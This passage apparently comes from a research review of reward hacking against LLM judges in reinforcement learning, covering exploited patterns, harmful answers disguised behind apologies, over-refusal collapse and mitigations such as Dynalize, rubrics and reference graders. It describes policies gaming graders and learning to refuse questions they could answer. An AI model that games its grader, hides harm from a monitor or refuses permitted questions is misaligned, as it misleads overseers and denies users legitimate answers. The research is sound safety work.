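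In two of the runs, blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often made no difference, because the policy had been exploiting a different one and did so again. In the other two, blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and the policy then used a different pattern.

In one of those two runs, the policy moved to the pattern with the next highest exposure, as the researchers had predicted. In the other, the pattern with the next highest exposure was a fake system message, which did not spread. The judge accepted it on 30% of problems but also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the message offered little advantage. The policy exploited the pattern with the third-highest exposure instead.

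Blocking the most exposed pattern is therefore better than blocking the one that looks worst in a test of the judge, but it may help only briefly. This approach is harder to apply to refusals. A rule that rejected every answer containing "I can't help with that" would also reject real refusals, and a rule that rejected only refusals followed by harmful content would have to recognise that content, which the grader failed to do.

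Developers can instead add rules throughout training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* introduces Dynalize, which finds patterns that are spreading in the policy's answers and penalizes them in the reward. In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, policies trained with Dynalize could train for longer and gave better answers than those trained with the reward model alone. Without the penalties, some patterns spread to most answers and to the policies' reasoning, which the reward model did not directly score.

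Dynalize cannot penalise a pattern until it has appeared, so a safety policy would have to produce some disguised harmful answers first. The program would also need to detect them, and a repeated phrase is easier to detect than a harmful omission or a plausible false claim. The researchers trained on one task at a time and did not test how the method works when several kinds of task compete.

Wahi combines fixed rules with a judge in another way. A language model proposes changes to a prompt, and a judge reviews only the changes that pass mechanical checks. The checks stop some exploits, such as deleting the rubric, but they cannot determine whether a new instruction makes sense. The system still uses a language model for that, and Wahi acknowledges that a model repeatedly revising its proposal could learn to satisfy the judge instead of fixing the problem.

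### Separate scores for separate questions

An itemized rubric breaks one verdict into several questions, so a grader can record that an answer apologises without treating the apology as evidence of safety. The total score can still reward surface features, depending on how the developer combines the items. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for an apology, a respectful tone, an offer of an alternative and the absence of harmful instructions. An answer with usable harmful instructions could score 3 out of 4 by meeting the other three criteria, while a respectful refusal with no apology or alternative would score 2.

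The weights that Mu and colleagues fitted avoid this by ranking answers with disallowed content last. Their results are some of the best evidence for itemized rubrics in safety, because they come from a training run and other graders confirmed the gain.

A detailed rubric does not guarantee a better result. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) scored each step of an answer on seven qualities, including logic, factual support and new information. Two of the scores were meant to counter padding and needless length. If logic or factual support scored below 0.5, the lower of those two scores replaced the weighted average, so high scores on the other qualities could not compensate.

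Using this system as the reward for a policy with 3 billion parameters produced no measurable improvement over ordinary GRPO. Removing individual scores made no significant difference either. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the final step, which turns the seven scores back into one number. But the experiment used only 500 training questions per task and one random seed, which is too small to establish that explanation, and it could also have missed a modest benefit.

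Limiting what a judge could decide when choosing among finished answers worked better. For questions with retrieved documents, one rule keeps the majority answer unless the judge prefers an answer that appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer does not appear there. If neither appears there, the rule can accept a repaired answer that does. On 300 questions, this rule selected the right answer 17.3% of the time, compared with 15.7% when the judge chose freely and 15.3% for a majority vote.

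The gain over the judge was only five questions, and a test for exact wording rejects correct paraphrases. A safety grader could similarly quote any usable instructions before giving its verdict. An apology would then be less likely to decide the verdict, although the grader could still miss instructions it did not recognise. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Graders with a reference answer

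For factual questions, a developer can give the judge the correct answer. Yue and Vance did this with Qwen3.5-9B. At its strictest setting, this judge had led Llama to refuse 98% of the questions about former capitals that it knew the answers to. When the judge's prompt included the correct answer, the same judge produced policies that refused none of these questions.

The judge with the reference also did better than the answer key on the dataset where literal text matching had rejected many correct answers. Llama scored 61.1 before training, 59.8 after training with the key, and 65.1 after training with the judge and reference. But one of the judge's two Qwen runs on this dataset ended with a policy that answered "I don't know" to everything.

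Without references, a strictness setting that seems harmless with one judge can cause many refusals with another. When Yue and Vance set four judges to accept as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 42% and 38% of the known former capitals with the Qwen and Mistral judges, but only 3% and 7% with Gemma and OLMo. At the strictest setting, the figures for Gemma and OLMo rose to 91% and 89%.

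Giving a judge the reference answer does not by itself prevent exploitation. The judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments had the correct answer, but policies still learned to pass several of them with a single bracket or an empty claim. No policy exploited xVerify, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers, which accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems. Such training does not guarantee resistance, however, because policies did exploit the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the same purpose.

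Newer and larger judges varied just as much. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, whereas Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the strings on more than 1.5%. The researchers did not train against Qwen3.8-27B because they predicted that exposure would be too low for exploitation to begin.

The policies in Yue and Vance's experiment also had fewer chances to exploit a judge. They could write no more than 32 tokens, a KL penalty kept them close to the starting model, and nobody had planted deceptive strings. These conditions may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

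When no reference answer exists, a policy's own samples can sometimes supply one. Yue and Vance sampled answers from the policy before training, then rewarded it for giving the answer that most of those samples gave. The method needed 24,000 short answers and no judge, and none of the 18 runs at the standard setting collapsed into answering "I don't know" every time. But the developer needs some labelled answers to decide how many samples must agree. One policy scored 3.4 points lower than it did when trained with the answer key, until the researchers raised the requirement from 20 matching samples out of 32 to 27.

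This method would be risky for harmful requests because a model's most common answer may be the harmful one. People would have to write a different kind of reference, such as a list of details that would make an answer useful to an attacker. That list would take time to prepare and could omit a method that the policy finds.

### A separate grader or a stronger one

A developer with access to one strong grader can use it as the reward or reserve it for measuring the results. In Lyu and colleagues' schedule, training for 300 steps required 76,800 verdicts, and testing 200 answers at the start and every ten steps required 6,200, about 8% as many. If the strong grader costs ten times as much per verdict as the training grader, using it as the reward would multiply the grading bill by ten, while using it only for the tests would add about 80%.

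Using a stronger grader to supply the reward can improve what the policy learns. In Yue and Vance's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received no reference answers, yet the policies it trained kept answering every question about former capitals that they knew the answer to. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* concludes that stronger judges are less biased but still biased. In Wang's mathematics experiment, even the best judge came to accept almost half of the policy's wrong answers. When the grader that supplied the reward also scores the trained policy, a higher score could reflect better answers or more of the mistakes that grader accepts.

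Reserving the strong grader for evaluation gives the developer another measurement but does not correct the reward, so the policy can still exploit the cheaper grader until someone notices and stops the run. The developer also has to avoid using the strong grader's scores too often to choose among versions of the policy, because this selects for that grader's errors as well.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one grader for training and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation. The panel's verdict on each rubric item requires all three models to agree. Each model's agreement with human graders in medicine and science (macro-F1) was between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, about as high as people's agreement with each other on similar tasks. The training grader and the panel use the same prompts and rubrics, so a gap between their scores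 points to errors by the training grader. But if the rubric gives credit for an empty disclaimer, both scores could rise.

Both options are less effective when the graders share blind spots. Suppose training leads a policy to produce 100 harmful answers that the training grader misses. A reference grader that misses 10% of harmful answers at random would flag about 90 of them. If it instead shared the training grader's blind spot for 70 of the answers and missed 10% of the other 30, it would flag only 27. Using it as the reward would correct those 27 answers, but the policy could keep producing the other 73.

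Something similar happened in the harmlessness runs that used WildGuard as the reward, where Qwen3Guard missed the hidden harm that gpt-oss-120b detected. A developer therefore needs to check that the reference grader can detect what the training grader misses. Choosing a reference grader from a different model family makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

People can check for errors that the graders share, though this takes time and human labels can be wrong too. Yue and Vance collected 600 labels from 91 crowdworkers to check 200 of the verdicts behind their results, and the crowdworkers agreed with 93% of the verdicts they could settle. A check of this size is feasible after a training run, but it would be much harder to collect the tens of thousands of human verdicts needed to provide the reward.

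| Design | Evidence | Remaining weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt about content only | Edited answers: flips fell from 19.9% to 1.7% (Zhou and colleagues) | One judge, never used as a reward | Almost no computation; possibly more false alarms on refusals |
| Reasoning guard model | Edited answers: no wrapper flipped more than 1.2% (Zhou and colleagues) | Not tested there as a reward; other reasoning guards are vulnerable | Longer output for each verdict |
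| Training data with altered answers | Training runs: better policies in *RRM*, but retraining on exploited behaviours failed elsewhere | New artifacts; little evidence on harm | New data and retraining |
| Switching off shortcut components | Edited answers: average failures fell from 16.4% to 3.4% (Feng and colleagues) | Uneven results, never used as a reward | One GPU for the search; more false alarms in some guards |
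| Jury | Edited answers: some improvement; training runs: policies still refused 85% and 95% of known former capitals (Yue and Vance) | Shared errors | Verdicts from every member; over-refusal if the voting rule is strict |
| Blocking a known pattern | Training runs: exploitation began 10 and 20 steps later (Lyu and colleagues) | The policy moves to another pattern | Little computation, but someone must find the patterns |
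| Penalties updated during training | Training runs: longer training and better answers with Dynalize | Acts only after a pattern appears | Continuous monitoring |
| Itemized rubric | Training runs: safer policies for Mu and colleagues, no gain for Zhang and colleagues | Flaws in the rubric or in how it combines the items | Time to write the items and set their weights |
| Reference answer | Training runs: no known former capitals lost (Yue and Vance), but policies exploited other judges that had references | Harmful requests rarely have a single reference answer | People must write or check the references |
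| Separate evaluation grader | Training runs: can reveal hidden harm | Does not correct the reward; shared blind spots | About 8% more verdicts in the example above, plus human checks |
| Stronger grader as the reward | Training runs: no known former capitals lost with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Yue and Vance) | Remaining biases; no independent measurement | A higher price for every training verdict |
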